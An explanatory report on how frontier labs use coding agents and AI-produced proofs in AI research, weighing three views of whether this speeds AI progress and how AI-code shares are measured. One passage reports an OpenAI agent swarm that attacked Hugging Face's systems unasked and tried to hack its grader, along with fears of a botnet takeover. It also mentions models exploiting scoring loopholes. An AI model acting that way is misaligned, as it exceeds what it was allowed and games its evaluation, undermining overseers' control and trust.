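# AI-written research code and AI-produced proofs at frontier labs, and what they mean for the pace of AI progress

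## How frontier labs build AI, and which parts AI now does

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. Most of their research relies on code to test ideas, prepare data, train models and measure the results. In 2026 researchers at the leading labs largely stopped writing this code by hand and turned to coding agents, which are AI systems that take an instruction in words and write, run and correct code over many steps. That year, AI systems also produced proofs for well-known open problems in mathematics. Both developments are relevant to how fast AI will improve, because building AI requires programming and mathematical reasoning.

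AI research automation, or AI R&D automation, means handing such work over to AI systems. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. It also reports that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

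### From an idea to a finished model

A new model starts with ideas for improving on the last one. These may concern the architecture (how calculations are arranged inside the model), the training data or the training procedure. A full-size training run is far too expensive to do for every idea, so researchers first train small models. They change one thing, compare the result with an unchanged copy, and repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether any gain holds up as the model grows. The code at this stage consists of edits to the training program, scripts that launch the runs, and scripts that analyse and plot the results. Many ideas fail at this stage. Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort.

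Meanwhile, engineers prepare the data by gathering text, code and images, removing duplicates and junk, and mixing the sources in chosen proportions. They write programs to do this on enormous collections, and a mistake in a filter can throw away useful material without producing an error message.

Pretraining comes next and is the longest single run. A program has the model predict the next fragment of text, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it, and repeats this over the whole collection. The run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers write most of the code beforehand. It splits the model across the chips, saves progress and restarts the run after a failure. Somebody has to watch the run for trouble, such as a sudden jump in the prediction error.

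A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Labs improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. This works best on checkable tasks, meaning those whose results a lab can test easily and reliably, such as passing a suite of software tests or proving a stated theorem. Engineers have to build the tasks, the simulated computers in which the model acts, and the scoring programs. If a scoring program has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it.

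Evaluation means running the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and testing it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Evaluation code presents the tasks, records the model's actions and grades them. Labs use the results to help decide whether to release the model and what to try next.

The infrastructure beneath all of this consists of clusters of chips, the software that divides them among experiments, and the systems that run finished models for users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

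The stages are less neatly ordered in practice. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, catalogued over sixty research tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It considered sorting them by training stage but decided against it, partly because a task like writing code for experiments occurs at several stages. The share of work that agents can take over also varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working on their own succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that serves finished models.

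Research code differs from product code in ways that matter for any count of how much code AI writes. Customers use product code for years, so engineers review it, test it and keep it readable for future maintainers. A researcher may write a script to answer one question and never open it again. Product code also usually comes with some description of what it should do, whereas the right output of an experiment isn't known in advance. A bug in an experiment can therefore produce a believable but false number, without the complaints that a bug in a payment page tends to provoke. Companies usually count merged code, which is code accepted into the shared codebase, so their counts leave out many drafts and one-off scripts. Some research code does need to be at least as reliable as a product, such as the program that runs a months-long pretraining job.

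### Three ways of working with AI

In the first way of working, roughly from 2023 to 2025, the AI system made suggestions and a person carried out every action on the computer. A researcher described a function to a chatbot, copied the reply into a text editor, ran it, and pasted any error message back. Other tools completed code inside the editor. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study, noted that one such assistant, Copilot, was already in large-scale use and that software engineering was a large part of AI research.

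Coding agents removed that step, because an agent can open files, edit them, run the program, read the error and try again. Anthropic launched its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it.

By 2026 agents could work for hours at a stretch and delegate parts of a job to other agents, so one researcher could run several tasks at once. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. OpenAI found that, at list prices, the median researcher's use of agents came to $2,400 a day in October 2026, and use at the 90th percentile came to $23,000. People still specify the work, review the results and decide what to do next. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as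 Claude produces it.

### Uplift, acceleration and recursive self-improvement

Uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what fourfold uplift would mean (Mythos is a Claude model). A company has fourfold uplift if it would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have all its technical staff do four hours' worth of work in each hour, with no loss of quality and no burnout. This includes meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding, so a fourfold gain in coding alone would amount to less than fourfold uplift.

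Acceleration is how many times faster AI models' capabilities improve than in an earlier period. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI research automation must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train models and run experiments and agents.

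A large uplift can go with a small acceleration because research needs more than labour. A researcher who prepares experiments five times faster still has to wait for chips to run them on. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* notes that a fivefold speedup in labour, which is what it measures, need not make research five times faster.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how much AI coding speeds up research at Anthropic, where staff in the second quarter of 2026 merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, then under a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, research output per person is the quantity of code to the power 0.5 times the quantity of everything else to the power 0.5.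 Eight times the code therefore multiplies output per person by 8^0.5, or about 2.83. To convert this into the overall speed of research, Kwa uses the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimated exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With compute unchanged, research goes 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, times as fast.

Under Kwa's assumptions, an eightfold rise in code makes research only 1.77 times as fast. Some of his colleagues at METR dispute those assumptions, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but any exponents below 1 would shrink the gain at both steps. Capabilities would rise more slowly than research speed if each further improvement were harder to find.

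Measurements from inside Anthropic show a similar gap. Staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports them side by side. The productivity figure rests on informal polls and interviews, so part of the gap may come from staff overestimating their productivity.

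AISI and Anthropic use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems developing more capable successors with no human involvement, and Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point. OpenAI uses the term for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. It is already happening under that looser definition, which explains some of the apparent disagreement about whether it has begun.

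### A scale for automation

Many arrangements are possible between a lab without AI and a lab without people. Epoch AI rates each task in its catalogue on a scale from AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level. For example, a task might be to test whether a stricter filter for duplicate pages in the training data improves a small model.

| Level | What AI contributes | The filter experiment at this level |
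|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The researcher writes the filter, trains the models and interprets the scores alone. |
| AL1 | Occasional convenience | A chatbot looks up a command or polishes the write-up. |
| AL2 | Assistance with parts of the task | AI drafts the filter code; the researcher checks all of it and runs every step. |
| AL3 | Large chunks, under close direction | An agent writes the filter and later runs the comparison; the researcher makes the choices in between and puts the pieces together. |
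| AL4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | The researcher asks whether a stricter filter helps. An agent designs the test, trains the models and reports; the researcher corrects its course and approves the conclusion. |
| AL5 | The whole task | AI carries the experiment from start to finish with little or no human involvement. |

Each rating applies to a single task, so a lab can have one task at AL4 and another still at AL2. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also points out that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress became self-sustaining. Some tasks may become unnecessary, since AI systems might not need the summary memos that researchers write for one another.

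### Scores and proofs

Measuring whether capabilities are rising faster requires a scale that stays useful as models improve. A single benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once they score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles one used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25%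 and a model at 150 should score 72%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since the size of a point depends on these modelling choices, "twice as fast" on the ECI means twice as many points per year, not twice as much intelligence in any deeper sense. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

Mathematics has a stricter kind of check. A proof written in prose and symbols for human readers skips steps that an expert can fill in, and other mathematicians have to find any mistakes by reading it. A formal proof spells out the argument in a programming language, so that software can check every step against the rules of logic. Lean is one such language, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems, on which new proofs can build. When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions in use,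 whether a person or an AI wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a subtly different theorem. If an AI wrote a formal proof of something like the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, readers would have to inspect the statement and its definitions instead of a long argument. Formal proving also suits reinforcement learning, because software can check the results.

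### The feedback loop

Frontier labs use their AI models to help build better ones. A lab deploys a model as a set of agents that write code, run experiments and repair the cluster, so the lab can try more ideas in the same time. It builds the ideas that work into the next model, which can then do tasks the previous one couldn't. AISI calls this a potential feedback loop and sees reasons why progress could either speed up or slow down. For now, each cycle has to wait for chips to become free and for people to decide which experiments to run on them.

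## Three views of what the automation means

Most people in this debate accept that AI now helps to build better AI, but they disagree about how much this speeds up progress and whether the effect will grow. The loop view is that AI already speeds up AI research a great deal, and that the effect will strengthen with each new model. The bottleneck view is that the work does go faster, but compute, human judgment and diminishing returns determine the pace of progress. The checkability view is that code and proofs are unusually easy to check, so success with them is weak evidence about the rest of research.

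Some people hold parts of more than one view. For instance, the fullest statement of the loop view also contains several of the best bottleneck arguments.

### The loop view

Marina Favaro, who heads Anthropic's research institute, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, set out the loop view in June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Their argument comes down to this:

1. Agents already do most of the engineering, and they match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that somebody has specified well.
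2. Most AI progress comes from work of this kind. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
3. People still have better research judgment, but this may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire.
4. Each better model can take over more of the work on its successor.

AI progress is speeding up, and the speed-up will grow unless a shortage of chips or electricity, or a deliberate decision, limits it.

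The effect of automation depends largely on whether incremental work drives most progress. If rare, brilliant ideas mattered most, automating everything else would achieve little. Favaro and Clark accept that such ideas exist and give the Transformer (the architecture behind today's leading models) as an example, but point out that ideas that important arrive years apart.

Favaro and Clark also argue that the speed-up doesn't require AI to acquire good research judgment, because each researcher can direct far more work if agents do nearly everything except choose directions. They think even this cautious reading implies a compounding acceleration, but it more clearly supports a large one-off gain. Once researchers spend the whole day choosing directions, AI can't free up any more of their time, and further gains have to come from agents carrying out those choices better or more cheaply.

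Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls. In another, AI does most of the development while people go on setting directions and judging results. In the last, AI systems build their successors alone. They think the evidence points to the middle case, and they consider a stall unlikely because none of the abilities they measure has stopped improving. Clark's personal forecast is bolder. He gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*

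### Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a stronger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. He used the term in its looser sense, whereas Anthropic had used the strict sense in June.

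Amodei's second concern was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is evidence about how well AI agents can be controlled, but weak evidence about the speed of progress. The two concerns are linked because faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem.

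He therefore wants companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models give safety researchers plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
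- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects stopping AI development altogether. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he also wrote that AI can't yet build its successors without human intervention but could soon. His main tool is a waiting period during which a lab may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has started with 14. Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

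A waiting period delays when a new model starts work on its successor. If a lab puts a better model to work on its research every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 15%, and a 90-day wait by at most about 100%. These are upper limits because older models keep working during the wait. Under the bottleneck view, either wait would matter less, because something other than the newest model's labour would be limiting progress.

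Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its models as powerful, and it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had already called its June talk of a possible pause "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the listing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The delayed training run partly weakens that charge, because a delay sets the company back. Concern also extends well beyond Anthropic's leadership. More than 1,300 employees from every US frontier AI company signed an open letter asking the government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan's *should we pace ai self improvement*.

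### Forecasters who expect a stronger loop

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, goes further than Amodei. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that there is no clear bottleneck. His evidence is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found AI capabilities improving about twice as fast as before. He notes that this puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress co-written by the forecaster Eli Lifland, who also supports the loop view.

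Outsiders can't easily check the claim about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. Readers know only that METR's staff observed no bottleneck strong enough to prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz regrets the redaction and accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could still appear. Later evidence may also be hard to check. By early December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he was complaining that labs weren't giving outside evaluators the full access they had promised.

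The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, expects the speedup in AI research to grow from today's twofold to fourfold and then eightfold. He reasons that AI systems already speed up research greatly despite obvious weaknesses, so better systems should speed it up more. Many lab researchers expect something similar. According to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*, most of those the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed for an October report thought recursive self-improvement could begin within 3 to 12 months.

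### What Google's executives have claimed

Google's leaders publicly moved towards the loop view during the autumn, although the company's measurements gave it limited support. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said the feedback loop was beginning to show, pointing to new versions of Gemini, Google's AI model, released only weeks apart. Frequent releases are weak evidence, because a company can release the same progress in smaller steps.

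On 14 October Google released a video of a round-table discussion about its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. In it, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to get onto the treadmill of recursive self-improvement, according to Business Insider's account, which IT之家 relays in Chinese. Jawa Pos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026) also reports his remark that Google's researchers and models now work side by side on the next version.

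Google DeepMind was more cautious in its safety report on Argon, from the same week. The company surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and reported no significant end-to-end speed-up in AI research, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Its internal index of model improvement had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the earlier 0.091, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute. Brin's remark can still be true, since models can help build their successors without measurably speeding up the process.

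Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call on 28 October that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, and that he expected further acceleration over the next year (The Free Press Journal, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). Those teams build products, so the figures bear only indirectly on AI research. A columnist in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* understood the call to mean that investors should expect rapid improvement because of recursive self-improvement, but this paraphrase is weaker evidence than Pichai's own words would be.

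The strongest claim came on 30 November from Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August. He said AI's growing role in developing new models was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). In October his company had given a different explanation for Argon's gains. Google released several more models in the six weeks between the two statements, so either the evidence had changed or he was describing it more generously.

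### The bottleneck view

Supporters of the bottleneck view accept that agents do a great deal of the work. They argue as follows:

1. AI progress needs compute, data and human judgment as well as labour, and coding agents mainly add labour.
2. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up set the overall pace.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

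Therefore a very large rise in code, or in each researcher's output, produces a much smaller rise in the speed of AI progress, and the gains may shrink over time.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the data didn't yet show an intelligence explosion. Google DeepMind's October report gives his view some support, since people at the company still play the key role in choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run has gone wrong.

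Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, makes the claim about slow parts precise. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. With p at 90%, the job can't go more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before.

AlphaEvolve, Google's AI system for finding better algorithms, made a 23% improvement to a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini. Total training time fell by only about 1%, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. If the 23% refers to speed, the routine had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

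Favaro and Clark accept Amdahl's law and say Anthropic has already run into it, with engineers producing code faster than their colleagues can review it and staff generating more ideas than the company can pursue. They also think companies may get better at finding and removing such obstacles. They disagree with the bottleneck view mainly about how much work remains for people, and put direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the total. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up in labour to twentyfold if that share were 5%, but to twofold if judgment and review took up half of the work.

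Some of the remaining work may also be awkward for AI. Hindustan Times cites negotiating to buy a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. The same article warns against being confident about this, because designing new algorithms had seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it.

People on both sides accept that there are diminishing returns, and Linch accepts that they are steep. He cites an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, that AI has made the research work about ten times as fast, while capabilities improve only twice as fast. If the same relationship held at higher speeds, the acceleration in capabilities would equal the research speed-up to the power 0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Capabilities would then improve four times as fast with a hundredfold speed-up in research work, and eight times as fast with a thousandfold speed-up.

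This crude calculation rests on one forecaster's estimate, but it shows that the next doubling could be much harder to get than the last. Supporters of the loop view can reply that AI labour may grow very quickly, since a lab can run more copies of a better model, and that AI may find ways to get more out of each chip. They still need an argument that these gains will grow faster than the difficulty does.

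### The checkability view

The checkability view starts from how labs train their models:

1. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, and code and formal proofs are unusually easy to check.
2. Much of research has no comparable check. A lab may learn only months later whether a question was worth asking, and sometimes it never finds out.
3. Skill that a model gains on checkable tasks carries over only partly to other tasks.

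Therefore rapid gains in code and proofs are a poor guide to how soon AI will do the rest of research.

Marcus and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks, are among the most prominent sceptics. Marcus has long argued that language models do badly on problems unlike those in their training data, which supports the claim about partial carry-over. LeCun has argued more broadly that scaling up such models won't produce human-level intelligence. That doesn't settle the question of pace, because a system could fall well short of human-level intelligence and still make AI research much faster.

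The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the argument to Amodei in an interview early in 2026. Amodei had given 90% odds that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within ten years, but had named hard-to-verify tasks as one reservation. Patel replied that this implied the models weren't general. Amodei answered that they already generalise a good deal, and that even if they didn't, AI could still do everything that people can verify, including a software engineer's work. Mowshowitz, who recounts the exchange in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees with Amodei. He thinks models often do well on tasks that labs can't verify, though less well than on those they can, and that many tasks that look uncheckable consist of checkable parts.

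In a later reply, Linch says METR's finding about the labs suggests that AI research is closer to a well-defined field like mathematics than to running a business. AI systems in mid-2026 could solve some very hard mathematical problems but couldn't independently run a medium-sized internet business. If AI research were mostly like running a business, these systems should have sped it up very little.

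The inference has a gap, because the speed-up could come entirely from the checkable parts of the work, such as writing code and tuning experiments, while people do everything else. In that case the checkability view would be right about what AI can't do, and AI progress could still have doubled in speed. The checkability argument is stronger against forecasts that AI will soon do the whole job alone, because that would require AI to handle the parts that nobody can easily check.

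### Who changed their minds in November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, moved some forecasters towards the loop view. METR estimated that AI use could account for about 80% of the acceleration, as Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports.

The result surprised METR's team, which hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, whose exponents for labour and compute Kwa used, had expected capabilities to improve only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Mowshowitz changed his own forecasts only slightly. He thinks outsiders should have believed the people inside the labs who had been warning for months that progress was speeding up.

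Much of the new information came from models that Anthropic uses internally and hasn't released. Their scores make it much harder to argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate, as a sceptic could from public models alone. They also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

The earlier forecasts may not have been far wrong, since METR's range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and its lower end meets the top of Greenblatt's forecast. The evidence also comes from a single company, and Google's October figures showed no clear acceleration. A supporter of the bottleneck view can accept METR's central estimate and still expect progress to level off, because the estimate describes a past period.

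### Where the views part

The disagreement begins with what the code figures measure. A company can report that AI wrote most of its merged code, but the total may include long-postponed repairs and extra tools that nobody would otherwise have built. Such work can be useful without speeding up development of the next model. The loop view holds only if a good part of the new code is work that researchers were waiting for.

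It also matters whether more code leads to more finished experiments and better models. Supporters of the bottleneck view expect code to grow much faster than results, because changes will pile up unreviewed and experiments will wait for chips. If results keep up with code, their case is much weaker.

All three views depend in part on whether AI can choose research problems. If its research judgment improves along with its other abilities, the largest remaining human bottleneck starts to disappear. Otherwise, the time and attention of a few good researchers will limit what the agents can achieve. Evidence on whether skill at proofs carries over to AI research is relevant to this question, because a proof starts from a statement that someone has already chosen.

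Another question is whether progress has sped up and, if so, how much of the speed-up AI itself has caused. Supporters of all three views could accept that models are improving faster. They would expect the pace to depend on the next round of spending if they credit larger budgets, and to rise with the next model if they credit AI labour.

The last question is whether the speed-up can sustain itself. Linch thinks that even if the pace doubles only once, AI could surpass people in every cognitive domain as early as 2028 or 2029. If the speed-up continues, he considers 2027 increasingly plausible.

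## How much research code AI writes

AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, by the companies' own counts. Both counts combine research code with code for products and internal tools, so the share for research alone is unknown from these figures. OpenAI's reports focus on its researchers, but they mainly measure how much those researchers use agents rather than the share of code that agents write.

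### Anthropic's count

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%. Anthropic defines this as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code when scripts and experimental code are included. That estimate may describe research better, because researchers leave much of their code unmerged, but unlike the 80% figure it is not a measurement.

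Anthropic thinks the 80% figure is conservative for two reasons. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not attributed to Claude include some that nobody typed, such as files that ordinary software generates. People therefore write by hand only part of the remaining lines, which make up at most 20% of the total.

### What counts as a line written by AI

A shared codebase records an author for each change. To count AI-written code, a company can have its agents sign their changes, or it can log the lines that agents produce and look for them later in the merged code. Either method works well when nobody edits an agent's file afterwards. But if an engineer renames a variable in one of the agent's lines, the company could credit that line to either of them. Anthropic hasn't said how it counts such lines.

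Labeling a whole code change as AI-written can hide more human work than labeling individual lines. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, AI agents can submit proposed changes, called pull requests, under their own names. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined pull requests by the agent version of Copilot and found that developers who stepped in, for example to ask for a fix or a different design, typically did so about twice. Those pull requests were still listed under the agent's name. For most types of change, pull requests with human intervention were more likely to be accepted, perhaps because the help improved them or because developers only stepped in on the promising ones.

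Line counts don't measure the work that goes into instructions. An engineer might spend a morning working out exactly how a function should behave and then describe it to an agent in three paragraphs, and every line would still be counted as the agent's. Line counts also leave out deletions, even when deleting code is the hard part of a repair.

The choice of definition can change the result a great deal. Suppose a researcher merges 1,000 lines in a week:

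- An agent wrote 800 of them, and the researcher then edited 200 of those.
- The researcher typed 100 by hand.
- Ordinary software generated the other 100 automatically.

The agent also wrote 3,000 lines of scripts to launch runs and plot results, which the researcher used once and didn't merge.

| What the company counts | AI's lines | All lines | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, crediting AI only where nobody edited its work | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
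| Merged lines, crediting AI with everything it drafted | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| The same, without the automatically generated lines | 800 | 900 | 89% |
| Merged lines and one-off scripts, crediting AI with everything it drafted | 3,800 | 4,000 | 95% |

All four percentages accurately describe the same week. The scripts affect the percentages a lot, and research produces many scripts. The percentages also count every line equally, although the 100 lines the researcher typed might contain the new idea and the other 3,900 might be the routine work needed to test it.

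### Redwood's criticism of the 90% claim

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. News articles reported the "absolutely true" remark without the qualification.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim that autumn. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and close to 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, even scripts that ran only once, but Redwood argued that most people wouldn't understand the claim that way. It asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure, with a definition,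 in a formal document such as a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model).

Redwood also argued that even if AI did write 90% of the code, this would be less impressive than it sounds, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. For example, an engineer who still types 1,000 lines a week and has an agent add 9,000 lines of marginally useful tools reaches 90% without handing over any of the original work. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive at a 90% share.

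Anthropic's 2026 figures largely provide the definition that was requested. Like Redwood, Anthropic separates merged code from the wider total, and both numbers are now high. The figures don't show that Amodei's 2025 claim was right, because the share was above 80% in May 2026 but could have been 50% the previous autumn. It seems to have risen quickly in between. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% in January.

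Redwood had expected the prediction to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. The figure of "over 80%" in month 14 doesn't show whether merged code had reached 90%, so even Redwood's slower timetable may have been slightly too fast. Redwood's point about low-value code still stands, since the percentage of lines written by AI doesn't measure their value.

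### Google

The share of Google's new code that is AI-generated rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Pichai announced the latest figure on 22 April. It counts AI-generated code that engineers have approved, and covers everything Google builds, including Search and Chrome. Google has also been moving from code completion to agents, as Jacobs describes in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, so the increase may understate how much the work has changed.

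Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of research on self-improving AI, reports that only 11.9% of Google's pull requests involved very little human interaction. This figure is second-hand, and its meaning depends on how much interaction Google counts as "very little". It is compatible with the 75%, which is a share of code rather than of pull requests. AI could write three quarters of the lines while people gave instructions or asked for corrections on almost nine in ten pull requests. The 11.9% is therefore more useful than the 75% for judging how far AI can work without people.

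Other companies' percentages are hard to compare with Google's. In April 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that this differs from Google's measurement. Meta has instead set targets, expecting 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed in the first half of 2026.

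Incentives to use AI can inflate measures of how much code it writes. Jacobs reports that Google has in some cases tied AI tool use to performance reviews, which gives staff a reason to have an agent make changes they could have typed faster themselves. Redwood had a similar worry about Anthropic, where employees may use Claude as much as possible to learn how to work with it and to test the product.

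Outside the leading labs, the shares appear to be lower. The company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals and found that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That is a little below Google's 50% that autumn, but Sonar's definition is looser. A study in the journal *Science*, which Nolan also cites, measured published code and found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions on GitHub from the United States. Python is the main language of AI research, but most of the code on GitHub is unrelated to AI research.

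### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI reports what its researchers' use of agents would cost an outside customer at list prices. The company's own costs are presumably lower. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | |
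| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The August figures come from OpenAI's September report and the October figures from its November report. The September amounts come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, and the March amount from a blog post by the investor Tunguz. Together, they imply that the median researcher's use rose about 170-fold in roughly seven months.

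OpenAI also measures how long agents run, counting eight hours of work by one agent as an agent workday. In October each researcher ran about 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). That equals nearly two agents running around the clock, or about eight agent workdays for each day worked in a five-day week. Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their daily peak.

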